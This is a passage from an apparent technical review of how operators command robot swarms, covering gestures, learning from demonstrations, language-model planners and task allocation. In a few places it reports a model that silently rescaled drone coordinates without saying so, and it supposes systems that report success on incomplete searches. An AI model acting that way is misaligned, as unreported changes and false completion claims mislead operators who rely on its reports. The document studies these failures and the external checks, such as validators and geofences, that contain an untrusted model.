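The robots can agree with each other and still misread the operator. The method adds up their estimates as if each were independent evidence, so several robots with the same bad view can become confident in the same mistake. The robots' coloured lights show the operator what they have decided. In *Multi-Operator Gesture Control of Robotic Swarms Using Wearable Devices*, wearable devices capture the gesture instead, so no robot needs a clear view of the hand.

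The operator may want to address only some of the robots. In *Human-swarm interaction using spatial gestures* (2014), Nagi, Giusti and colleagues let an operator with coloured gloves select one drone or a group by pointing with both hands. The drones use the operator's face to estimate their position relative to the operator, which they need to determine whether the gesture points at them. In *Gesturing at Subswarms* (2014), Podevijn, O'Grady and colleagues had an operator use gestures to allocate and guide parts of a swarm of real robots. The robots displayed feedback themselves, so the operator did not need a separate screen. Such feedback can help an operator notice that the wrong group has responded.

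The designers of these systems chose the gestures themselves, but Kim, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *User-defined Swarm Robot Control*, asked 15 people which gestures they would use. Participants saw pictures on a screen of small tabletop robots before and after a change, and made whatever gesture, touch or spoken command they thought should cause it. They did this under 76 conditions, with 1, 5 or 20 robots, near or far away.

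People used one or two fingers, a whole hand or both hands, depending on how many robots they were commanding. Many pointed to send a single robot somewhere, and moved two hands together or apart to merge or split a group of 20. To make 20 nearby robots grab an object, people commonly took hold of two of them and put them next to the object, leaving the software to infer what the other 18 should do.

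These results show how people would like to command robots, but not whether robots could recognise those commands. Kim and colleagues programmed the robots' response to each task in advance and triggered it after the participant finished, regardless of the gesture. Eleven of the 15 participants had a background in engineering or computer science.

### A hand that sets the swarm's shape

A pointing gesture specifies where robots should go but not how they should behave on the way. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by treating each robot as a particle in a simulated fluid. A camera tracks the operator's hand, and the hand's outline marks the area the robots should fill. An open hand makes the fluid runny, so the robots can flow around obstacles, and a closed hand makes it thick, so they pack together and can push things. Raising the hand increases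 the space between the robots.

Three forces determine how the velocity of robot *i* changes:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = \mathbf{f}_i^{\text{fluid}} + \mathbf{f}_i^{\text{repulsion}} + \mathbf{f}_i^{\text{shape}}$$

The fluid force controls the robots' spacing and how closely each matches its neighbours' speed and direction. The repulsion force prevents collisions, and the shape force draws robots around the obstacles into the marked area. The operator's hand therefore steers the robots in two ways, by changing the parameters of the local rules and by creating a virtual environment. The system is not fully decentralised, because the software plans the shape force over the whole workspace.

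In tests without a human operator, the best setting depended on the task, which is why someone has to choose it. In 50 attempts at each task, the runny setting got all 16 robots past the obstacles in 98 per cent of attempts but moved an object to its goal in only 36 per cent. The thick setting succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts at the obstacles and in every attempt with the object.

Seventeen participants then directed 16 simulated robots in virtual reality, comparing the fluid system with a baseline. The baseline assigned one robot to each joint of the hand and used a standard collision-avoidance method with fixed settings. The two systems performed about equally well on simple tasks. The hardest task was to push an object out of the way and then bring all the robots through the gap within two minutes.

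| Result on the hardest task | Fluid system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who succeeded | 17 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Average time when successful | 38.5 s | 76.9 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 30.3 | 62.7 |
| Sense of controlling the swarm, out of 7 | 5.96 | 3.97 |

The complaints about robots left behind were about the baseline. Participants saw robots drift out of the hand shape and get caught on obstacles, and some found that moving the hand to correct this pushed the robots even further out of place. With the fluid system, several said they could think about where the swarm was going instead of watching individual robots.

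The comparison does not show that a fluid is the best model for a swarm. Eguchi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come simply from having settings the operator can change, which the baseline lacked. They expect the operator's hand to do the same work with a larger swarm, but they tested no more than 16 robots.

Physical robots brought a different problem, a delay between moving the hand and seeing the robots respond. The radio link allowed a new command only every tenth of a second, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before moving in a new direction. At a conference in 2025, 88 visitors used the system to move small robots around a table, and the delay was their most common complaint in a questionnaire afterwards. They rated their sense of control 3.8 out of 5 on average.

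### Learning a goal from demonstrations

Some goals are easier to show than to describe with gestures or settings. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each situation, and software searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with examples of good behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain them.

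A common method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(s)$$

The vector **φ**(*s*) describes situation *s*, for example by how close each robot is to a target, and the weights **w** state how much each feature matters. The expected total reward of a policy π is then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi), \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}(s_t)\right]$$

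where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The vector **μ** records how much of each feature a policy produces over time, and the demonstration has its own value, **μ**_E. The software looks for the weights that put the demonstration furthest ahead of all the policies it has tried so far:

$$\mathbf{w} = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \mathbf{w}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_E - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j)$$

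It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list and repeats the process until a policy comes close to the demonstration.

This search is much harder for a swarm, because each added robot multiplies the number of possible joint situations. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, simplified the problem for swarms of identical robots that observe only their surroundings. If two such robots swap places, only their names change. If the starting conditions also favour neither robot, the same observation must have the same expected value for both. The software therefore needs to learn only one local reward function and one policy for all the robots.

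Šošić and colleagues tested the method on a flock of 200 simulated robots that followed the Vicsek model. Each robot observed only the angle between its own heading and the average heading of its neighbours. The software learned to reward small angles, and the resulting flock lined up nearly as well as the original.

That observation contains no compass direction, so robots shown a flock flying north could learn to fly together but not to fly north. Šošić and colleagues point out that the absolute direction did not matter in their test, but it would matter to an operator who wanted the flock to reach a particular building.

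Their method also needed recordings of a swarm that already behaved as desired. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement for missions in which only the robots' final positions matter. Its system, Demo-Cho, takes examples of those positions, infers a reward and assembles control software from ready-made behaviours. The features it uses are each robot's distance from coloured patches on the floor and from its nearest neighbour.

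Gharbi and colleagues gave Demo-Cho five demonstrations for each of four missions with 20 small robots. They compared it with two design methods that received the true scoring formula for each mission. All three methods performed similarly in simulation and worse with physical robots, where Demo-Cho still roughly matched the better of the other two. Demo-Cho had 50 times as many simulation runs as the other methods, to make up for having to infer the goal.

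In one mission, the robots had to spread across an arena while avoiding three black patches. Yet the average learned weights rewarded having a robot close to each patch and gave little importance to the distance between robots. Apart from two outliers, the robots still performed satisfactorily. The learned reward probably fitted the demonstrations because robots spread over a small arena will usually include some near each patch. Reusing that reward in an arena with all three patches in one corner could draw robots there and leave the rest uncovered.

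### Why one demonstration fits several goals

Suppose the rescue coordinator finds a gas leak at the foot of the school's flagpole and places six robots in a ring around it to keep people away. The software counts how many robots are three metres from the leak and how many are three metres from the flagpole. Both counts are six in the demonstration, so different weights on the two features explain the demonstration equally well. Engineers then seal the leak, and another pipe bursts 20 metres away.

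| Weights (leak, flagpole) | Score of the demonstration | Score if the ring moves to the new leak | Score if it stays at the flagpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (½, ½) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With the weights (0, 1), the robots copy the shape and form a perfect ring around a harmless flagpole, where it serves no purpose. Their behaviour fails the tracking condition because it does not change with the facts that mattered to the coordinator.

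Šošić and colleagues give a general condition that shows how wide the choice is. Let **R** list the reward for every state of the swarm, and let **V** list the total reward a robot can expect from each state onwards if every robot follows the demonstrated policy, which picks action *a*₁. The reward explains that policy exactly when

$$\mathbf{P}_o\mathbf{P}_{a_1}\mathbf{V}\ \ge\ \mathbf{P}_o\mathbf{P}_a\mathbf{V}\quad\text{for every action } a, \qquad\text{where}\quad \mathbf{V}=\mathbf{R}+\gamma\,\mathbf{P}_{a_1}\mathbf{V}$$

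The matrices **P**ₐ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another when a robot takes action *a*, and **P**ₒ contains the probability of each state given what the robot observes. The condition is that no other action has a higher expected value than the demonstrated one. Many rewards meet this condition. Doubling a suitable reward gives another, and so does adding the same amount to the reward in every state. Even a reward of zero everywhere meets it, because every action is then equally good.

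Limited sensing can make the ambiguity worse. Šošić and colleagues prove that any reward that explains the behaviour of robots that can see the whole swarm also explains it for robots with only a local view, but the reverse need not hold. The local rules that let a swarm grow can therefore make it easier to misunderstand what a demonstration was for. Choosing the weights with the widest margin produces a single answer, but the margin is not evidence of what the operator wanted.

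More demonstrations help only if they distinguish between the possible goals. Five rings around the same flagpole would leave the coordinator's software as uncertain as one ring would. A single ring around a leak elsewhere would rule out the flagpole as the goal, because it would score six on the first feature and zero on the second. Gharbi and colleagues plan to study how the number and variety of demonstrations affect the result. The coordinator could also say what the ring is for, if the software can turn that sentence into a reward or a plan.

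## Turning spoken and written orders into plans

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can turn an ordinary sentence into instructions for robots. The operator does not have to learn gestures, prepare demonstrations or write code. The US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme aims to give military operators such software.

Most systems follow similar steps. The software transcribes speech, links the words to places and objects, records the intent in a structured form and breaks it into tasks. It then produces code or commands, checks them and, in some systems, asks the operator to confirm the plan.

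### From speech to places on a map

*CommandSwarm* accepts spoken or typed commands in several European languages and translates them into English. A safety classifier then rejects dangerous requests, and a language model arranges permitted actions into a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of actions and conditions that a robot follows. The faster of two speech models took about four seconds per command.

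The software also has to find out where "the school" is. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) gives an aerial map to a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, and prompts it for points to inspect. A building gets one point at its centre, while a forest or lake gets points spread evenly across it, because a drone sent only to the centre would leave most of the area unseen. If the points for several separate objects are evenly spaced in a line, the software discards the answer as made up.

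### The rescue order as a record

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, use a record with five main fields. A language model fills them in from the operator's words, marks on images, the earlier dialogue and the state of the site. The coordinator's order, "Search the three buildings, school first, and stay clear of the ambulance route", might produce this:

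| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The core action | Search |
| Target | The objects or coordinates | School, building 2, building 3 |
| Priority | Settles conflicts over resources | School highest |
| Constraints | Conditions or preferences that affect tactics | Keep off the ambulance route |
| Spatial context | The area the task covers | The three buildings and the ground between them |

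A person can read this record and correct it before any drone moves. But the priority field adds another reading of "school first". Priority matters only when tasks compete for resources, so a planner with enough drones could search all three buildings at once.

The record also has no field for reasons. Suppose the school is to be searched first because children may be inside, and a teacher then reports that they all got out. The school keeps its priority because nothing in the record links that priority to the children.

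Suppose the coordinator adds, "If you hear voices in another building, ask me before you move anyone." This request doesn't fit under task, target, priority or area. The model could leave it out, or enter it as a constraint, which would help only if the planner could pause and ask. The planning algorithm that Ji and colleagues set out takes the record, the state of the site, background knowledge, software documentation and worked examples as inputs, but not the operator's original sentence. A request missing from the record can therefore be lost without an error message, and the coordinator would have to notice its absence from a plan that otherwise looks correct.

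A list of permitted actions can hide the same kind of loss. In *CommandSwarm*, a parser refuses any behaviour tree that contains an action outside its list. The operator gets an error if the model invents an action called "listen for voices", but the parser accepts the tree if the model ignores the request. With no worked examples in the prompt, training on 2,063 artificial examples raised the share of accepted trees from 0 to 72 per cent. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised it to 98 per cent. These figures measure whether the robots can run the tree, not whether it does what the user meant.

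### Putting the tasks in order

Once the record exists, the model in Ji and colleagues' system analyses it, retrieves suitable tactics, assigns roles, sequences the tasks and writes the code. It has to work out dependencies that the operator did not mention, such as the need for one drone to map the obstacles before another flies low among them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, do not leave the order of tasks to the language model. They write the mission rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when:

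$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{norm}} \wedge \bigwedge_{e} \Box\left(\varphi^{e}_{\text{obs}} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\varphi^{e}_{\text{rep}}\right)$$

Here φ_norm describes the planned tasks, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Whenever the robots observe an event *e*, such as an injured person, the right response must eventually follow. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a map of permitted states and the transitions between them. It then searches for plans that reach an accepted final state, and the language model works out the steps within each task.

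Logic forces someone to choose between readings of "school first". Let *s* mean that the search of the school is finished, *s*₀ that a robot has entered the school, and *b* that a robot has entered another building. With U for "until" and ¬ for "not", two of the readings are:

$$\neg b\ \mathcal{U}\ s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg b\ \mathcal{U}\ s_0$$

The formula on the left keeps every robot out of the other buildings until the school has been searched, while the one on the right only requires the search to start there. Neither expresses the wish to send most of the robots to the school, which is about how many robots go rather than the order of the search. Software can prove that a plan satisfies one of these formulas, but it can't prove that the formula matches what the coordinator meant.

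"Eventually" sets no deadline in the mission formula, so a plan that rescues an injured person after three hours still satisfies the formula. Chen and colleagues therefore also score plans by finishing time, cost and remaining steps, and search for those with low scores.

### Code, tool calls and target positions

A language model can pass its plan to the robots in several forms.

| Output | When the model runs | Advantage | Weakness |
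|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Before the mission, or when the operator wants a change | People can test it before launch | Errors can hide in code that runs |
| Tool calls, such as "take off" or "go to this point" | Throughout the mission | The plan can change with new information | Every call is another chance to make a mistake |
| A target position for each robot | Once per order | Easy to show on a map | Describes where robots end up, not how or why they go there |

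*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) has the model write code in advance and issue no commands during live operation. A user demonstrates a gesture and describes in words what the robots should do in response. The model then writes the code, which the user can try in a simulator. The resulting behaviour matched the request in 91.4 per cent of 270 code-generation trials. Requests for simple motion always worked, but requests for a new shape worked only about 69 per cent of the time when they weren't fully detailed.

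In one demonstration, the operator saw that two new gestures produced the same behaviour and explained the problem in words. The model changed one line of code, and the whole correction took 25 seconds. The mistake was visible because the operator could watch the robots from above.

Other mistakes in code are harder to see. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, one model rescaled all the coordinates before sending them to the drones, which shifted every route, and didn't report the change. Sautenkov and colleagues replaced that code with a fixed tool that allocates the routes and dispatches the drones. The model can still choose the wrong places to visit, but it can no longer rescale their coordinates.

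Shibu, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *SkySim*, limit the model to a list of target positions. A separate program then computes the velocity of each drone 20 times a second:

$$\mathbf{v}_i = K_p(\mathbf{p}_i^{\text{goal}}-\mathbf{p}_i) + \sum_{j:\,d_{ij}<r} K_{\text{rep}}\,(r-d_{ij})\,\hat{\mathbf{n}}_{ij}$$

The first term moves drone *i* toward its target. The sum pushes it away from any drone *j* closer than *r* = 0.8 metres, where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them and **n̂**ᵢⱼ points away from drone *j*. With *K*_rep = 2, two drones 0.6 metres apart push each other away at 0.4 metres per second. When Shibu and colleagues sent ten simulated drones to the same point, this program kept them from colliding.

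The model produced correct positions for every simple shape tested, with 3, 10 and 30 drones. Planning took about 34 seconds for 3 drones and 50 seconds for 30. But a list of final positions cannot express an order such as "stay clear of the ambulance route", so the coordinator would need another program to enforce that limit along the way.

### Checks outside the model

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes checks that work however unreliable the language model is. Validators reject a bad plan before it is used, while filters alter a dangerous action as the robot carries it out. Runtime monitors track the mission and switch to a fallback when trouble is near. A filter can block only the violations that its model of the robots can predict.

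In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) treat the language model as an "untrusted commander". Their server validates every command, requires extra confirmation for destructive ones and enforces a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace. No aircraft left the permitted airspace in 110 trials that tested the geofence.

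A geofence around the ambulance route would protect the street the coordinator marked at the start. If the ambulances switched streets, the geofence would still protect the original street instead of the new one.

### What operator confirmation catches

In plan confirmation, a person reviews the finished plan before the robots carry it out. This is separate from approving single actions during a mission. In Ji and colleagues' system, the operator sees a short summary and can also open the model's reasoning and inspect the code. If the operator rejects the plan, the model plans again with the objection as a high-priority constraint.

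Ji and colleagues tested this with ten drone operators: three experts, four with intermediate experience and three novices. Each used four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials. Three drones had to map obstacles, search for survivors and relay radio signals. A collision, a broken radio link or entry into a dangerous wind zone counted as failure.

| Result | Operators write the code | Basic model | System without confirmation | Full system |
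|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeeded | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The full system cut mission time by 64.2 per cent compared with people writing and debugging Python programs by hand. But a rescue service would more likely use something like the Ukrainian system, in which the operator marks an area on a map. The study does not show how much time a language model would save over that method.

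The reported 7 per cent rise in success is seven percentage points, and the reported 42.9 per cent fall in workload is 42.9 points, or about 60 per cent. Ji and colleagues also write that human feedback raised the workload score from 28.3 to 42.8, but in their table the version with feedback has the lower score. If the table is right, operators found reviewing plans less work than letting the system run on its own, a result the paper does not explain.

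They write that confirmation leads to "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". Their results do not support a claim that broad, since six of the 100 missions with the full system still failed after an operator had approved the plan. Confirmation can ensure that the drones run the code the operator saw, but it does not remove errors the operator missed in that code.

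Confirmation clearly helped, since 38 per cent of missions failed without it. But half of those failures involved wind zones that appeared after the mission had started. Operators who told the system to avoid an area after a weather alert were giving it new information rather than correcting the model's reasoning. The higher success rate with confirmation includes both kinds of help, so it does not measure how well people spot bad plans.

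In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of everyday assistants, people reviewed plans written by a language model before the software carried them out, and some missed the errors. Plausible plans could lead users to trust steps that were wrong. A rescue coordinator knows more about the task than a typical user of such an assistant but has less time to read the plan.

### Missions with no human after launch

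In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), a user states a mission for ten simulated drones, and a language model carries it out through tool calls, from take-off to landing, without human intervention. Six models attempted four missions, with ten runs each: covering an area with a planning tool, covering it without the tool, forming a star, and collecting sensor readings to decide whether to irrigate a field.

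| Model | Coverage, with tool | Coverage, no tool | Star | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Low | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The two coverage columns use different standards. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. Without it, only one drone had to take off and land inside the area, provided there were no collisions. GPT 5.2's scores of 20 per cent with the tool and 100 per cent without it are therefore not evidence that the tool made it worse. With the tool, it often got the drones to their places but failed to land them all properly.

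In the irrigation mission, the model had to turn on the water if average humidity was below 57 per cent or average temperature was above 30°C. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. GPT tended to irrigate when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended to leave the water off when irrigation was needed. A few lines of code would apply this rule correctly every time, so there is little reason to leave the decision to a language model.

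The system also had guardrails, short instructions that the software adds when something looks wrong. For example, if the model tries to end the mission while a drone is still in the air, the software adds an instruction to check the drones again and finish the missing steps. Iannoli and colleagues conclude that guardrails make the system much more reliable. However, they compared runs with and without the planning tool but did not do the same for guardrails, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

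### Later tests with newer models

Some later results with stronger models are much better. In October 2026, Sautenkov and colleagues reported 255 simulated missions with Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max. The order was one sentence that named no location, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". One to five drones then looked for a burning building, a wildfire, a vehicle collision or an oil spill, and found the target in 244 missions.

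In the missions with burning buildings, the average flight time for *N* drones followed a simple rule:

$$T(N) \approx 332 + \frac{174}{N}\ \text{seconds}$$

By this rule, two drones take about 419 seconds, compared with 506 for one. Adding more drones could save at most about another 87 seconds, because each drone still has to fly from the base to the area and back. An operator could use such a forecast to decide how many drones to send. But another type of curve fitted the data equally well, so the rule is a poor guide to how long fifty drones would take.

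No operators took part. A mission counted as a success if at least one reported image showed the incident, and a typical mission produced 37 images. In the wildfire missions, a median of 57 per cent of the images showed the fire. In five of the 11 failed missions, the model chose no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image checker did not report it. An operator could catch the first kind of failure by looking at the proposed points on the map, but only if they knew where a fire was likely.

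Longer missions remain harder. Ramos Silva and Burke tested eleven models in more than 1,000 simulated flights, and eight of the models completed at least 90 per cent of six standard flying missions. But when a model supervised a much longer mission that a fixed script had already flown successfully, six of nine scored trials failed. The state of the whole mission was recorded only in the text the model was working from, while the tools tracked single legs of the flight. Some tools' reports were nevertheless worded as if they covered the whole mission, and the models acted on them. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that whichever part of a system holds the mission's state should also report on its progress. They tested individual drones and leave swarms for future work.

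In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 3 to 30 simulated drones on 1,500 written tasks. The models received information only about what was near each drone, and hidden checks determined whether they had completed the task. The best system passed 70 per cent of all tasks but only 54 per cent of those that required several drones to coordinate. It often completed most of a task but missed one required drone or target. In the rescue, such a system might search two buildings thoroughly and report success without entering the third.

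### Orders that could mean several things

Some systems fill gaps in an order by guessing. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) uses common sense to complete vague household requests before dividing them among robots. This works well when the guess is obvious and a mistake would do little harm, but it shifts control over what an order means from the operator to the software.

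A language model can misclassify orders even when it only has to sort them into a few categories. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), a model sorted instructions into new obstacles, new tasks and changes of priority. It made mistakes only on highly ambiguous instructions, including five new tasks that it classified as obstacles. If it made the same mistake with an order to search the school gym, the robots might avoid the gym.

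A robot can instead ask the user what an unclear order means. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes two earlier methods that do this. KnowNo asks clarifying questions while it plans, and CLARA first separates clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones, then asks about the ambiguous ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear orders for a kitchen robot, with suitable questions and answers, for comparing such methods. It separates ambiguity about personal preferences, common sense and safety. This distinction is useful because a wrong guess about which cup to bring is less dangerous than a wrong guess about which container can go in the microwave.

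Software does not always recognise an ambiguous instruction. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025), the better of two models distinguished ambiguous instructions from clear ones with 82.5 per cent accuracy. Misclassifying an instruction can lead software to ask a needless question or to guess what an unclear instruction means without asking.

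There seems to be no published test of clarifying questions with tens of robots. A question about the order itself, such as "Should we finish the school before starting the other buildings?", takes the coordinator no longer with thirty robots than with three. But the number of questions that arise from what each robot finds can grow with the group. A useful test would measure both kinds, including how often the software should have asked but did not.

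### Tests with tens of robots

Nazzari and colleagues had three people each steer 50 simulated robots through generated gesture controls, and all 18 trials succeeded. But the operators used language only to set up or change the controls, and steered the whole group with gestures.

Chen and colleagues ran the fullest test of a language-based planner at this scale. One operator supervised 40 simulated flying, legged, tracked and wheeled robots in a chemical plant for 11 minutes. The system handled 41 tasks, including fires, leaks and casualties, and divided them into 155 smaller jobs. In a separate comparison with more tasks, it completed 96 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent for the best rival.

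The operator made 140 inputs during those 11 minutes, or one every 4.7 seconds. That is a demanding pace for someone who also has to understand the situation, although Chen and colleagues describe the interaction as sparse. With many of the inputs, the operator identified or verified things the robots had seen.

Without human verification, the score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. In a study where 18 volunteers checked the plans, the three with relevant expertise intervened more often and ended up with better plans.

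According to the abstract, the system lowered physiological stress by 49 per cent. In the results section, 49 per cent is the reduction in workload, which participants rated in a questionnaire, and the reduction in stress is 11.2 per cent.

Tests with physical robots used far fewer robots. Three operators supervised eight robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres, and each intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. The robots completed all eight tasks. None of the tests described here used more than eight physical robots with a plan that a language model had helped to write.

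Most of these systems also rely on central planning, so they provide little evidence about swarms whose behaviour arises from local rules. Chen and colleagues assume constant communication between the robots, the operators' tablets and a central server. In a damaged school with thick walls, some robots would probably lose that link just after receiving their orders.

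## Dividing tasks among the robots

Even when a language model writes the list of tasks, a separate optimisation program often assigns them to robots, a step called task allocation. That program can account for the operator's priorities only if someone has turned them into numbers or rules.

### The assignment problem

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, start from the utility of each robot for each task. The utility *U*ᵢⱼ of robot *i* for task *j* is the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost exceeds the quality. In the simplest case, the software looks for the allocation that maximises

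$$U=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,U_{ij}\,w_j$$

Here αᵢⱼ is 1 if robot *i* gets task *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the priority of task *j*. Robots and tasks are paired one to one.

Suppose the two other damaged buildings in the rescue are a multi-storey car park and a warehouse, and three robots are ready to leave. Their travel times in minutes are:

| | School | Car park | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
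| Robot 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Robot 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Robot 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

If the robots search equally well, the software only has to minimise the total travel time. The smallest total is 10 minutes, which comes from sending robot 1 to the car park, robot 2 to the school and robot 3 to the warehouse. But a robot then takes 7 minutes to reach the school, which the coordinator ranked first, and the other two places are reached sooner. Sending robot 1 to the school and robot 2 to the car park instead raises the total to 12 minutes but gets a robot to the school in 4.

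A weight *w* on the school's travel time can change the result. The software prefers to send robot 1 to the school when

$$4w+6+2<7w+1+2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>\tfrac{5}{3}$$

"School first" is now a numerical weight. A weight of 1.5 nominally gives the school priority, but the allocation is the same as with no priority. The threshold above which the weight changes the allocation also depends on where the robots are. If robot 1 were one minute further from the school, the weight would have to exceed 2.5. A coordinator who picks "high priority" from a menu may see neither the weight nor the threshold.

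Popović, Schlafly and colleagues used hidden weights of this kind in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*. Sixteen people played a game in which three simulated drones helped them avoid pursuers. In one version, the software added the areas a player had marked to its own map of places worth watching, and weighted each at 1. Players gave fewer commands with this version than when the drones relied on the player's marks alone. Experienced gamers scored slightly better with it, but novices scored best when the drones chose where to look on their own.

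### Harder kinds of allocation

Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by three distinctions:

- A robot can do only one task at a time, or several at once.
- A task needs one robot, or several.
- The software assigns only the current tasks, or also plans a schedule for later ones.

In the full rescue, each robot does one task at a time, each building needs several robots, and the work must be scheduled. This combination is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Chen and colleagues, who built the planner for 40 simulated robots in a chemical plant, report that a commercial solver needed more than 600 seconds to assign 15 subtasks to five robots.

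Practical systems often use a good allocation instead of the best one. If robot 17 gets a strange assignment, the operator cannot tell from the assignment alone whether there is a good reason for it or the search stopped before finding something better.

Gerkey and Matarić also assume that tasks are independent and exclude rules about their order, so an instruction such as "Finish the school before starting the other buildings" falls outside their classification. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) extends the classification to tasks that depend on one another.

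### Central assignment

When one computer knows all the travel times, it can solve the simplest problem exactly with the Hungarian method. The method relies on the fact that subtracting the same number from a whole row or column of the travel-time table lowers every allocation's total equally, so it doesn't change which allocation is best.

In the rescue, the computer first subtracts the smallest entry in each row (1, 6 and 2). It then subtracts the smallest remaining entry in each column, which is 1 for the school and 0 for the others:

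| | School | Car park | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Robot 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An allocation that uses only zeros must be the best, because no entry is negative. Here, robot 1 gets the car park, robot 2 the school and robot 3 the warehouse. The subtracted numbers add up to this allocation's total time of 10 minutes. If the zeros do not give every task its own robot, further subtractions create more zeros.

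Gerkey and Matarić used the method to solve problems with 300 robots in less than a second on an ordinary processor of the time. They thought central assignment was probably the better choice for systems with fewer than about 200 robots. But it works only if the robots can send their estimates to the computer and receive its answer.

### Auctions

In an auction, each task has a price, and each robot chooses the task with the highest value minus price. The price rises when several robots choose the same task. Suppose a building is worth 10 points minus the robot's travel time. At first, robots 1 and 2 both choose the car park, which is worth 9 to robot 1 and 4 to robot 2. Once its price passes 1, robot 2 switches to the school, which is worth 3 to it. Robot 1 would not switch until the price passed 3. At a price of 2, every robot chooses a different building, and the assignment is the same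 as the Hungarian method's.

Many systems use a simpler "greedy" rule, which repeatedly picks the robot-task pair with the highest utility among those left. For the basic problem, this always achieves at least half of the best possible total utility.

Gerkey and Matarić describe a variant from robot football, in which the software ranks the roles by priority and gives each one in turn to the best robot still available. In the rescue, this rule would send robot 1 to the school without needing a weight. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine what "school first" means before the coordinator gives any instruction.

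### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the need for a central auctioneer. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot keeps a bundle, which is a list of the tasks it plans to do. It also keeps a record of the highest bid it knows of for each task, and of the robot that made it. The algorithm works as follows:

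1. Each robot adds the task that would contribute most to its plan, as long as its bid beats the highest one it knows of. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it has no winning bid left to make.
2. The robots send their records to their neighbours.
3. A robot that learns of a higher bid for one of its tasks gives up that task and every task it added afterwards.
4. The robots rebuild their bundles and repeat the process until nothing changes.

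The robot has to give up the later tasks because its bids for them depended on the earlier one. For example, it may have bid high for the warehouse because it expected to be next door at the car park. If it loses the car park, that bid is no longer correct.

Choi and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, no two robots end up with the same task. If a task never becomes more valuable to a robot as it takes on other tasks, the total value of the allocation is at least half of the best possible.

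The same priority can have different effects in different algorithms. Suppose each robot may take one building and the school has a weight of 1.6. Robot 1 values the school at 1.6 × 6 = 9.6 and the car park at 9, so it bids for the school and wins. The Hungarian method would still send robot 2 to the school, because the weighted total is 14.2 minutes with robot 2 there and 14.4 with robot 1. An operator who has learned what a setting does on one system may therefore misjudge its effect on another.

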